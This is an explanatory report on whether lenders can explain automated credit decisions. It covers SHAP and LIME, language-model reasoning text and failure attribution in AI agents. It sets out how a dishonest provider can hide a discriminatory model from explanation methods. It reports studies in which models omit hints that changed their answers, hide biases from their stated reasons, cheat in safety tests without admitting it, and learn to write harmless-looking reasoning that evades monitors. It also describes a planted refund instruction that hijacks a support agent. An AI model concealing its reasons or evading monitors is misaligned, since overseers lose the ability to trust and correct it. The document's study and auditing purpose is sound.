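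Explanations can also disagree after a model is retrained. Income and the ratio of debt to income are closely related, so a model can rely on either and predict almost equally well. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features overlap like this, no method can rank all of them, describe each model correctly and give the same ranking after retraining. If a lender retrained such a model with different random starting numbers, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

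They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. That is sensible for a general statement about what predicts default, but less suitable for a refusal letter, because only version 3.2 scored the applicant. If that version happened to rely on income, the lender should tell the applicant so.

### Hiding a discriminatory model

People can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a lender could hide discrimination from both methods. This works because LIME and SHAP test a model on invented people, whose combinations of features often look unlike those of real applicants.

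For German Credit, they built a model with three parts. One part judged applicants only by gender, and another used only the size of the loan payments relative to income. The third was a detector, trained to tell real applications from altered copies, that sent the real ones to the discriminatory part and the copies to the harmless part. The model therefore judged real applicants by gender, but the explanation methods mostly tested the harmless part.

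LIME ranked the payment ratio as the most important feature in 91 per cent of test cases, and the attack stopped SHAP from ranking gender first in 85 per cent. The combined model matched all of the original discriminatory decisions when it was designed to fool LIME, but only 80 per cent of them when it was designed to fool SHAP.

The attack requires a dishonest party that controls the model and knows roughly how the auditor will test it. An honest bank faces little risk of this from its own explanations, but it could buy such a model from a dishonest provider. Researchers still treat the weakness as open. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2020 to 2026 on fooling explanation methods, as well as a finding that explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

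A simpler way to check for bias is to compare the logged results, which requires no explanations. Wachter and colleagues thought that large-scale statistics were probably the best way to find systematic bias. If a model judges real applicants by gender alone, the bank's log will contain one result for every man and the other for every woman. The detector can't hide this, because the applicants in the log are real.

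### Why an attribution may reveal nothing about a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the model may be moderately complex, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than random guessing at showing whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. The proof applies to any attribution method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the average score, and a feature that does not interact with others must get the same value as it would on its own.

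A SHAP value does not show how a small change in a feature would affect the score. SHAP values must add up to the applicant's score minus the average score, so in a model whose only feature is debts, the SHAP value of debts equals that difference. If both scores are 18 per cent, the value is zero, whether another €1,000 of debt would raise the applicant's score steeply, lower it steeply or leave it unchanged. The value also depends on the model's scores at very different levels of debt, which could change without affecting its scores near the applicant's level.

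The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten networks for each dataset and explained 20 cases per network. They checked whether the attributions showed which direction to change a feature, and whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other methods that rely only on the model's behavior near the case did much better on some tabular datasets but failed on others.

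Günther and colleagues later broadened this result. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than the prediction alone does. They proved that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals, which the 2022 theorem did not cover, are uninformative for smooth functions that may change arbitrarily fast. With such a model, an applicant who learns that €9,000 of debt would have been low enough still can't tell what the decision would be at €8,900.

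The same work also shows that SHAP values become informative for shallow trees, and counterfactuals for models whose scores cannot change too abruptly. For an additive model, whose score is the sum of separate contributions from each feature, SHAP describes exactly how the score changes with each feature. Explanation cards extend this to models that are nearly additive around one person, by reporting how far the real changes depart from the SHAP values. In one medical example, the card showed that a patient's predicted risk would fall with age, although the SHAP values suggested it would rise.

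The most direct remedy is to run the model repeatedly with slightly different inputs and compare the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 per cent reliability, whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features, provided its output cannot change too fast as the features change. That many runs would take a lot of computing for a very large model, but a typical credit model can score 20,000 invented applicants in seconds.

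### Should the bank use a model it can read?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use models simple enough for people to read, such as short lists of rules or sums of a few features, instead of explaining complex ones. If a separate explanation matched a complex model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and readers cannot tell whether it is wrong in theirs.

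Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The shorter model is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, and a swapped digit is much easier to notice among three figures.

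Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires complexity. For tabular data with meaningful features, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In her own work on New York's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could understand the results, it found errors in the data and improved the predictions more than changing the method would have. She adds that companies have a commercial reason to prefer complexity, since few customers would pay every time they used a model with three rules that fit on a card.

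Lundberg and Lee begin from the opposite view, that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Even a small gain in accuracy can matter to a lender. If a bank makes 100,000 loans of €10,000 and a better model prevents defaults on half a per cent of them, the bank avoids up to €5 million in losses. Applicants also gain, because a more accurate model refuses fewer people who would have repaid. On this view, it is better to keep the accurate model and explain it afterwards.

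Rudin's evidence is from 2018 or earlier and can't establish how large the performance gap between readable and complex models is for a particular bank today. The bank can measure this by training one of each on the same loans and comparing them on later loans. If they perform about equally, the case for the readable model is very strong. If the complex model is clearly better, the bank has to weigh that advantage against how reliably it can explain the model's decisions. The results of Günther and colleagues suggest that post-hoc explanations are reliable for every applicant only when the model is already fairly simple, so the bank can't count on dependable explanations if it uses a fully complex model.

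Even a readable model needs a careful explanation. Anyone can read the four-row table at the start of this section, but a SHAP summary of it misled the applicant. Sending the table itself would have been better.

### Where attribution is still useful

Attribution works well for credit models that are simple weighted sums. For these models, SHAP values describe the score correctly if the bank names the comparison group. But they don't show which features the applicant can change.

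For more complex models, attribution is most useful for suggesting what to investigate. If SHAP gives a large share to the application number, an engineer has good reason to look for a fault in the data. A wrong hint wastes an hour of the engineer's time, which is why Günther and colleagues are less worried about debugging than about legal uses. A supervisor should likewise treat a large share for postcode as a reason to test for discrimination. A small share does not rule out discrimination, because a model can be built to hide its use of a feature, as Slack and colleagues showed, and because other features can stand in for postcode.

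To advise applicants, the bank should start from counterfactuals and test them. It can run version 3.2 with debts of €9,000 to confirm the estimate of 14 per cent, then with €8,000 and €5,000 to check that paying off more doesn't raise it. It can also raise the applicant's age by a year or two and vary the income a little, since both will probably change before the next application. If the estimate stays below 15 per cent in every test, the bank can give the advice in its letter, along with the range it tested. If not, it should tell the applicant which changes would bring the estimate to 15 per cent or more.

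## Can a language model explain its own decision?

Suppose the bank replaces version 3.2 with a large language model that reads the whole application and recommends approval or refusal. Unlike an ordinary credit model, it can write out its reasons, so the bank might hope to explain refusals without a separate method such as SHAP. For application 48213, it might write that €14,000 of debt is high for an income of €3,100 and that two late payments suggest financial strain.

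The bank could file three kinds of material as an explanation:

- **Reasoning text**, often called a chain of thought, which the model writes before it gives its answer.
- **A justification**, which the model writes when somebody asks afterwards why it recommended refusal.
- **Internal evidence**, which researchers obtain by examining the calculations inside the network.

Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the bank must explain the procedure it "actually applied", so it needs to know whether the reasoning text is a true account of the model's computation. Researchers often assume that it is. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved such text. In 217 of them, the methods or safety arguments depended on this assumption.

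### Testing the reasons with a planted hint

Nobody can hold the reasoning text up against a list of the model's real reasons, because inside the network there are only numbers. Researchers therefore plant a cause they know about and check whether the text mentions it. The bank could do this as follows:

1. It runs 1,000 applications through the model and stores the recommendations.
2. It adds the sentence "The branch manager expects a refusal" to every file and runs them again.
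3. It keeps only the applications whose recommendation changed from approval to refusal, say 200.
4. It counts how many of those 200 reasoning texts give the manager's view as a reason. If 50 do, the rate is 25 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, with a subtler hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

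*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models trained to write long reasoning before they answer, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a bank shouldn't treat a longer explanation as more honest.

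Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including several leading ones from late 2025 and early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning text mentioned them in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do clearly better than smaller ones. The kind of hint also mattered:

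| What the hint told the model | Reasoning text mentioned it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 per cent |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9 per cent |
| The question's metadata gave this as the answer | 69.9 per cent |
| The automated grading system expected this answer | 77.7 per cent |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 per cent |

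The two hints that models mentioned least are also the ones most like what a loan file contains. A file may well show that the bank refused the same person last year or that a senior colleague has doubts, but it is unlikely to contain anything like a stolen answer key.

### How far to trust the percentages

These rates depend heavily on the design of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young suggests three causes: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of what counts as a mention. When he judged the same 10,276 answers by another method, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) is consistent with this. A provider that advertises a model as "90 per cent faithful" tells readers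 very little unless it also discloses the hints and the method of judging.

Chance can also distort the result. A language model may change its answer between two runs of the same prompt. If the new answer happens to match the hint, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint had no effect. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. It also includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The bank could also run each unchanged application several times and exclude those where the recommendation varies.

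Even a perfect score would cover only the planted hint. Barez and colleagues point out that a low rate of mentioning the hint is evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but a high rate does not show that the other stated reasons had any effect or that the text includes every important reason. They also cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

Another test changes the model's written reasoning instead of the question. A researcher deletes a step, or replaces it with its opposite, and lets the model continue. If the bank changes "two late payments" to "no late payments" in the reasoning and the model still recommends refusal in the same words, that step probably had little effect. But the edited text may look unlike anything the model would write, so if the recommendation does change, the oddness of the text could be the cause.

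Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without tampering. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different arguments each time. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is applicant A a better risk than B?" and "Is applicant B a better risk than A?" Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

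### Language models as loan officers

The most relevant evidence for a bank comes from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, who had seven language models decide on 2,500 invented loan applications. They were looking for attributes that affected the decisions but did not appear among the stated reasons. Their method works in four steps:

1. A separate language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might matter, such as religion or the formality of the writing.
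2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of an application that differ only in that attribute.
3. The model under test decides on both versions. If many more decisions flip in one direction than in the other, the attribute has an effect.
4. Another model reads the reasoning in the flipped cases. If no more than 30 per cent of the texts cite the attribute as a reason, the researchers report a hidden bias.

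Religion was one attribute that passed all these steps. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4 per cent of the responses cited religion. In one pair, the applications differed by a single sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

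A loan officer, a supervisor or the applicant could carefully read either of those texts in a letter and find nothing wrong, because the problem only appears when someone compares the two.

The applications were synthetic, and the software that altered them sometimes produced unlikely applicants. Language models also judged what counted as citing a reason, and Claude Sonnet 4 is no longer a recent model. The 3.7-point figure may therefore not apply to any bank's system today. But the method doesn't require access to the model's internals, and a bank can run it on its own system before assessing any real applicants.

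### Asking the model afterwards

If the applicant complains in March about a refusal in October, the bank could paste the application and the recommendation into the model and ask for the reasons. The model would be working from the same documents as any other reader. It would have no record of its October calculation unless the bank had stored one, and would produce an explanation that fits the file and the result.

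Even when asked immediately, a language model may not accurately explain how it reached an answer. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table, including an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had obtained the answer, the model generated an explanation of the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The explanation was clear and mathematically correct, but it left out the table.

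Young's results suggest a similar gap between the reasoning text and the answer that a user sees. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the information. Another possible explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, a bank that copies its refusal letter from the final answer may omit an influence that appears in the reasoning text.

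Asking models directly about misconduct is also unreliable. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, models that cheated in security tests rarely admitted it.

Human loan officers also make up respectable reasons after the event, and banks don't inspect their brains, so a bank might object to inspecting a model. Barez and colleagues reply that people in critical jobs face other checks, such as documents and cross-examination, while users often accept a model's text without any. They add that training can teach a model to keep an objective out of its text, and that inspecting a network is permissible, unlike inspecting an employee's thoughts. The first reply seems the strongest for lending. It also implies that the bank should check the model's reasons against the loan file, as it would an officer's.

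### Can the bank get the reasoning text at all?

A bank that uses a language model over the internet may never receive the full text of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what the main providers offered in May 2026. OpenAI returned a summary of the reasoning and the number of hidden tokens, but not the full text. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models returned neither by default. Google displayed the reasoning next to the response in its console.

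A model-written summary of a model's reasoning is further from the calculation than the original text. If the original text mentions the applicant's religion and the summary mentions only debts, a bank that logs only the summary will have no record that the model mentioned religion. The log should therefore show whether each entry is the full text or a summary.

### Why newer models may reveal less

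A model's reasoning text is most trustworthy when the model can't reach the answer without it. Someone multiplying two large numbers on paper relies on the figures they write down, so those figures show much of how they got the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that language models sometimes use text in this way on hard problems. A loan recommendation probably doesn't require it, because a capable model could compare the few figures involved before writing anything.

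Models are becoming able to do more kinds of task without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning text contains. Models that predict ordinary text better after their initial training are also better at solving problems this way, and some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can increase models' control over their reasoning text. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

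OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that the model's reasoning text contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's tests also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute describes these tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网科技 explains the finding in a Chinese news report, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

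Well-meant training can make this worse. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model kept misbehaving but wrote harmless-looking text. If the software company penalises its credit model whenever the reasoning mentions postcode, the model may keep using postcode but stop mentioning it. The bank's log would then look reassuring but no longer contain its best warning of the problem.

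### How researchers trace a calculation inside the network

The text a model writes may leave out the cause of its decision, so researchers also examine the network. A language model consists of layers, each with many components that pass numbers to components in later layers. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for a particular behaviour.

A common exercise uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In outline, the search for the circuit goes like this:

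1. The researchers run the model on the sentence and record the numbers on every connection.
2. They run it on an altered sentence, for instance with other names, and record the numbers again.
3. They return to the original sentence but replace the numbers on one connection with those from the altered run.
4. If "Mary" becomes much less likely, that connection matters. If nothing changes, it probably doesn't.
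5. They repeat this for the other connections, or estimate the effects with a faster approximation, and keep those with the largest effects.

This is an experiment on the network itself, so it can show causes that a reader of the reasoning text would miss. But the researchers have to make choices that often have more than one sensible option, such as how to alter the sentence, how to measure the change in the answer and how many connections to keep.

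### Would two analysts file the same claim?

Mahale (2026) tested how much those choices matter in *Explanation Multiplicity*. He studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections by his count, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. He varied seven choices, using only options from published software, and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A provider might want to use a circuit to describe the general logic of a system, which the AI Act requires in the technical documentation.

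A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement that a provider could file, such as that the behaviour arises mainly in the early layers and involves many components. Mahale then calculated how often two analyses led to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − [ sum over all statements of *n* × (*n* − 1) ] / [ *N* × (*N* − 1) ]

*N* is the number of analyses and *n* is the number that led to a given statement. If six of ten analyses pointed to the early layers and four to the late layers, the flip rate would be 1 − (30 + 12) / 90, or 53 per cent.

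The actual flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, produced by 41.1 per cent of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers, while the next, produced by 28.5 per cent, contradicted it by placing the behaviour in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a statement only if at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses support it, and the most common statement had just over half that support. He also wrote simpler statements for affected people about which part of the input mattered. Only two such statements were possible, but 39.5 per cent of pairs still disagreed, when the highest possible rate is about 50 per cent.

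Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 38.2 per cent, so the method does better than chance.

Mahale compared which sentences each circuit completed correctly and found that the circuits agreed barely more than expected by chance. This counts against the idea that they were different but equally good descriptions of one computation.

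The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale stresses that nobody has tested whether the result holds for larger models. The 73.2 per cent figure also weights every combination of choices equally. In practice, analysts copy each other's settings, so they would probably agree more often. But a provider could still try many settings and file the circuit that looks best. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) raises the same concern in its title.

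### The case for internal methods

The best evidence for internal methods comes from narrow questions. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which researchers gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that led to 4 and looked like an honest derivation. The researchers had to trace the network to find that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would give 4.

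Anthropic now uses such methods on its strongest models, which is much closer to practical use than a study of GPT-2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the internal readouts linked the model's recognition that it was in a test to a concrete choice it made. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Similarly, a bank that found an internal signal for religion would still need to know whether the signal altered any recommendations.

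Researchers can also build networks that are easier to trace. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which developers forced most of a model's connections to zero during training, which left compact circuits. Such a model has to be far larger than an ordinary one to match its ability, so the method is not yet practical for modern language models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, acknowledges that internal explanations are often incomplete and that the methods scale poorly to large models and long texts. It calls these open challenges, "not fundamental barriers". That may be right, but a bank has to explain refusals now. Internal methods are currently more convincing for testing one suspected cause than for giving a general account of how a model decides. The bank would also need the provider's help, because a customer who uses a model over the internet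 cannot inspect its internal workings.

### What stored reasoning text is good for

The bank should still keep the reasoning text wherever it can get it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than reading only its actions and answers. In the loan case, the text might give the income as €1,300, which would lead a reviewer to the swapped digits. It might use last year's limit of 20 per cent, or count a bonus as regular salary. If the officer read the text before refusing the loan, it is also part of what the officer considered.

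The text's contents are much better evidence than its omissions. If it gives the applicant's district as a reason for refusal, the bank has a serious matter to investigate, even though the district may have had no effect on the result. If it doesn't mention the district, the bank has learned almost nothing about whether the district mattered. An auditor who finds no mention of religion in 10,000 reasoning texts cannot certify that religion played no part, as the test with Claude Sonnet 4 showed.

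The bank also cannot base a promise to the applicant on the model's explanation. If the model wrote that debts of €14,000 were too high, the bank still has to test that reason with reruns, as it would for any other model, before it advises anyone to pay off debt. The bank should label the explanation as model-written in the log and keep the rerun results beside it.

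## Which step of an AI agent's work caused the outcome?

So far, one model has produced each recommendation in a single call. Suppose the bank now uses an AI agent, which takes a series of steps instead. For application 48213, the agent does the following:

1. It reads the application form.
2. It looks up the branch's address for the letter.
3. It retrieves a report from the credit register, which lists two late payments.
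4. It sends the applicant's figures to scoring model 3.2, which returns 18 per cent.
5. It compares this with the policy's limit of 15 per cent.
6. It drafts a refusal for the loan officer.

The late payments belong to another person with the same name. With a complete log, a reviewer could find the wrong report but still wouldn't know whether it caused the refusal, because the applicant's debts alone might have pushed the estimate over the limit. To find out, somebody has to run the agent again with the right report.

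The most visible step is often a poor guess at what caused the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to pay, makes the payment and confirms it to the customer. The money leaves at the third step, but that step only carries out the decision made in the second. Monitoring tools tend to flag steps that took a long time, produced a lot of text or came last. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale planned an experiment to test whether these features identify the real causes, but had no live regulated system to run it on.

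### When several agents share the decision

In larger systems, a coordinating agent divides the work among other agents. One might search the register, another check the applicant's identity and a third write the draft. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) identifies three problems with this arrangement.

The decision now emerges from a chain of delegated tasks rather than at one point. The evidence is scattered because each agent may keep its own log in its own format, without a common case number, and discard its instructions when it finishes. Responsibility also becomes unclear. The coordinating agent ordered the register search but has little information about how the search agent chose between two people with the same name, while the search agent had no information that a loan depended on its choice.

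An investigator may therefore learn that the search agent opened a certain report, but not what it had permission to do or which checks it had to make. Solozobov's record format has six groups of fields, and he examined which of them different systems fill without extra engineering. A system of fixed rules fills five, a model combined with fixed rules fills three, and a group of agents fills none. The bank's original system, a score with a written policy, is closest to the second kind, so the bank would lose records by moving to agents unless it added new logging. Solozobov based these ratings on his own analysis of how such systems work and did not test them on real ones.

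He proposes linking the records. Each agent would log the task it received, an identifier for the agent that assigned it, the limits on its authority, the tasks it passed on and its output. An agent's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision, so he wants ordinary software to confirm them where possible, for example by logging that a permission check took place. But if the search agent belongs to an outside vendor, the bank can't force the vendor to record any of this.

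Even a complete record may not show which step caused the outcome. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three cases. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because many small contributions produced the outcome together. Better logging fills the gaps, but finding a hidden decisive step takes an experiment. If no step was decisive, a bank that names one will mislead the applicant.

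### A chain of four steps

Mahale constructed an example small enough to work out by hand. His steps are bare numbers, but they could stand for parts of the loan agent's work:

- **Address:** a coin toss, 0 or 1, with no effect on the outcome.
- **Retrieval:** a coin toss, where 1 means a report with late payments and 0 a clean one.
- **Letter template:** another coin toss with no effect.
- **Recommendation:** the same number as the retrieval nine times out of ten, and the opposite number otherwise.

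The outcome runs from 0 to 1, and a higher number means a stronger case for refusal:

outcome = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × recommendation

In the run under investigation, the retrieval and the recommendation were both 1, so the outcome was 1. To measure a step's effect, an investigator resamples that step many times and subtracts the actual outcome from the average outcome of these reruns. The measured effect depends on how the later steps behave in the reruns.

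Suppose the later steps are also sampled again. Going back to the address then also repeats the retrieval, which finds late payments only half the time. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, so the address scores −0.50 although it has no influence on the outcome. The retrieval, which was decisive, also scores −0.50. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so more runs cannot separate them.

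The alternative is to keep the original randomness. A program makes a random choice by drawing a number, and in this run the recommendation step drew 0.77. Any number below 0.9 makes the recommendation match the retrieval. If every later step reuses its original number, a new address does not change the outcome. A new retrieval can still change it, because the recommendation will match the retrieval whether it is 0 or 1, and the average outcome is again 0.5.

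| Step | Score if later steps draw afresh | Score with the original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Address (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Letter template (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Recommendation | −0.05 | −0.05 |

### Why a score of zero cannot clear a step

Keeping the same random draws works on this run but fails on about one run in ten, when the recommendation step contradicts the retrieval, as it does if it drew 0.95. A report with late payments then gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, and a clean report gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1. Both equal 0.5, so the retrieval scores zero even though half the outcome comes directly from it. Making new draws for the later steps also gives zero on these runs.

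The two halves cancel completely only because they have equal weight. Mahale found no exact zeros at the other weights he tried, and kept the equal weights because they are the worst case for his method. He does not know how often a real agent would produce such a cancellation.

A step can also get a zero because its output isn't random. Scoring model 3.2 returns 18 per cent every time it receives the same figures, so redrawing that step changes nothing, however much the refusal depended on the score. Mahale calls this kind of zero "the absence of a measurement". The bank should instead force a different score, say 12 per cent, and see whether the agent still drafts a refusal. Shah's software lets a developer replace a tool's result in this way, as well as redraw a step.

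### Direct and mediated effects

The retrieved report affects the outcome both directly and by changing what the recommendation step does afterwards. To isolate the direct effect, an investigator changes the retrieval but forces every later step to repeat what it originally did. The rest of the total effect is the mediated effect, which works through later steps.

On the first run, the retrieval's total effect of −0.50 is the sum of a direct effect of −0.25 and a mediated effect of −0.25. On the run where the recommendation contradicted the report, the direct effect is still −0.25 but the mediated effect is +0.25, so the total is zero.

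Opposite effects are likely in any agent that checks its own work. A payslip with a higher income directly supports approval, but if it conflicts with the application form, a later verification step may raise a flag. In one of Mahale's variations, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The mediated effect is then 133 per cent of the total, so it can't be interpreted as a share. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share before he found that statisticians had identified the problem decades earlier. It is safer to report both effects with their signs.

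A weakness of the direct effect is that it can depend on behaviour the agent would rarely show. In the four-step chain, a clean report would lead to a recommendation of 1 only one time in ten, but the calculation assumes it always does.

### Why two sound methods name different steps

Shah's method samples the later steps again, so it needs a way to avoid attributing the outcome to the address. Shah's rule selects the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. In the four-step chain, that is the recommendation, which has a small effect of −0.05. When Mahale compared the methods on 60 runs, Shah's rule selected the recommendation every time, while Mahale's own method gave the retrieval the largest effect in 52.

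Both answers are defensible because they concern different questions. Shah's rule finds the point after which the outcome was settled, which here is the recommendation step, because until then there was a one in ten chance that the agent would contradict the report. Mahale's measure finds the step whose own action changed the outcome. Shah's answer would help a bank decide where to put a last check before sending a refusal, and Mahale's would help an applicant who wants to correct the facts.

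The disagreement also depends on how much the last step could vary given the earlier steps. If the retrieval fully determined the recommendation, redrawing the recommendation would change nothing, and Shah's rule would also identify the retrieval as the cause. The same is true of the refund example, where the refund followed automatically from the decision. A bank that tells an applicant or a supervisor which step caused a refusal should therefore state what it means by "caused".

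Sometimes a failure happens only when two steps both go wrong. Suppose the agent retrieves the wrong person's report and a checking step then fails to compare the dates of birth. Correcting either step would have prevented the error, so testing each step separately makes each look fully responsible. Shah divides responsibility among the steps with the Shapley value, the rule that SHAP uses for a model's inputs. In a constructed test where a failure required two faulty steps, those steps received shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about zero. Mahale's method tests one step at a time and does not cover failures that depend on a combination of steps.

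### Can the agent restart from the same point?

These methods all require restarting an agent partway through its work, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated environment at 24 points and continued from the saved copies. When the environment's tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, the copies departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points. With a failure rate of 20 per cent, they departed from it at 20 points.

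The copies had the same hashes and always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed that they differed from the original run. The snapshots did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position, every difference from the original run disappeared. The differences never changed the final result in this test, but the test involved no language model, so their importance for a real agent is unknown.

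Real agents can also be impossible to replay exactly. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 80 of 111 runs by coding agents replayed exactly, and the researchers dropped the other 31. Rerunning a loan agent also risks side effects, such as sending the applicant a second refusal. Shah avoids this by using simulated tools.

A language model's choices are also harder to keep the same between runs than a coin toss. The model's possible next tokens can be pictured as segments of a line, each as long as its probability, with the random number marking a point on the line. Changing one document shifts the boundaries between segments, so the same number may fall on a different token. In Mahale's simulations with 100,000 possible tokens and an 18 per cent difference between the two sets of probabilities, reusing the number produced the same token as little as 0.4 per cent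 of the time. The best possible method produced the same token 82 per cent of the time, but it needs the probabilities from both runs, so he wants providers to store them. He used artificial probabilities and has not tried this with a language model.

### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Reruns are slow, so developers would like a language model to read the log and name the faulty step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts marked the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have let the task succeed. This took three people about 84 hours, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their answers.

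The best method for identifying the responsible agent gave the model the whole log at once and was right in 53.5 per cent of cases. Going through the log step by step worked best for identifying the responsible step, with an accuracy of 14.2 per cent. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in identifying the step fell to almost zero.

Results have improved a great deal since then. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model turns each log into a map of which steps relied on which, then searches the map for the error. The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method identified the right step without access to the correct answer to the task.

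| Method | Automatically generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
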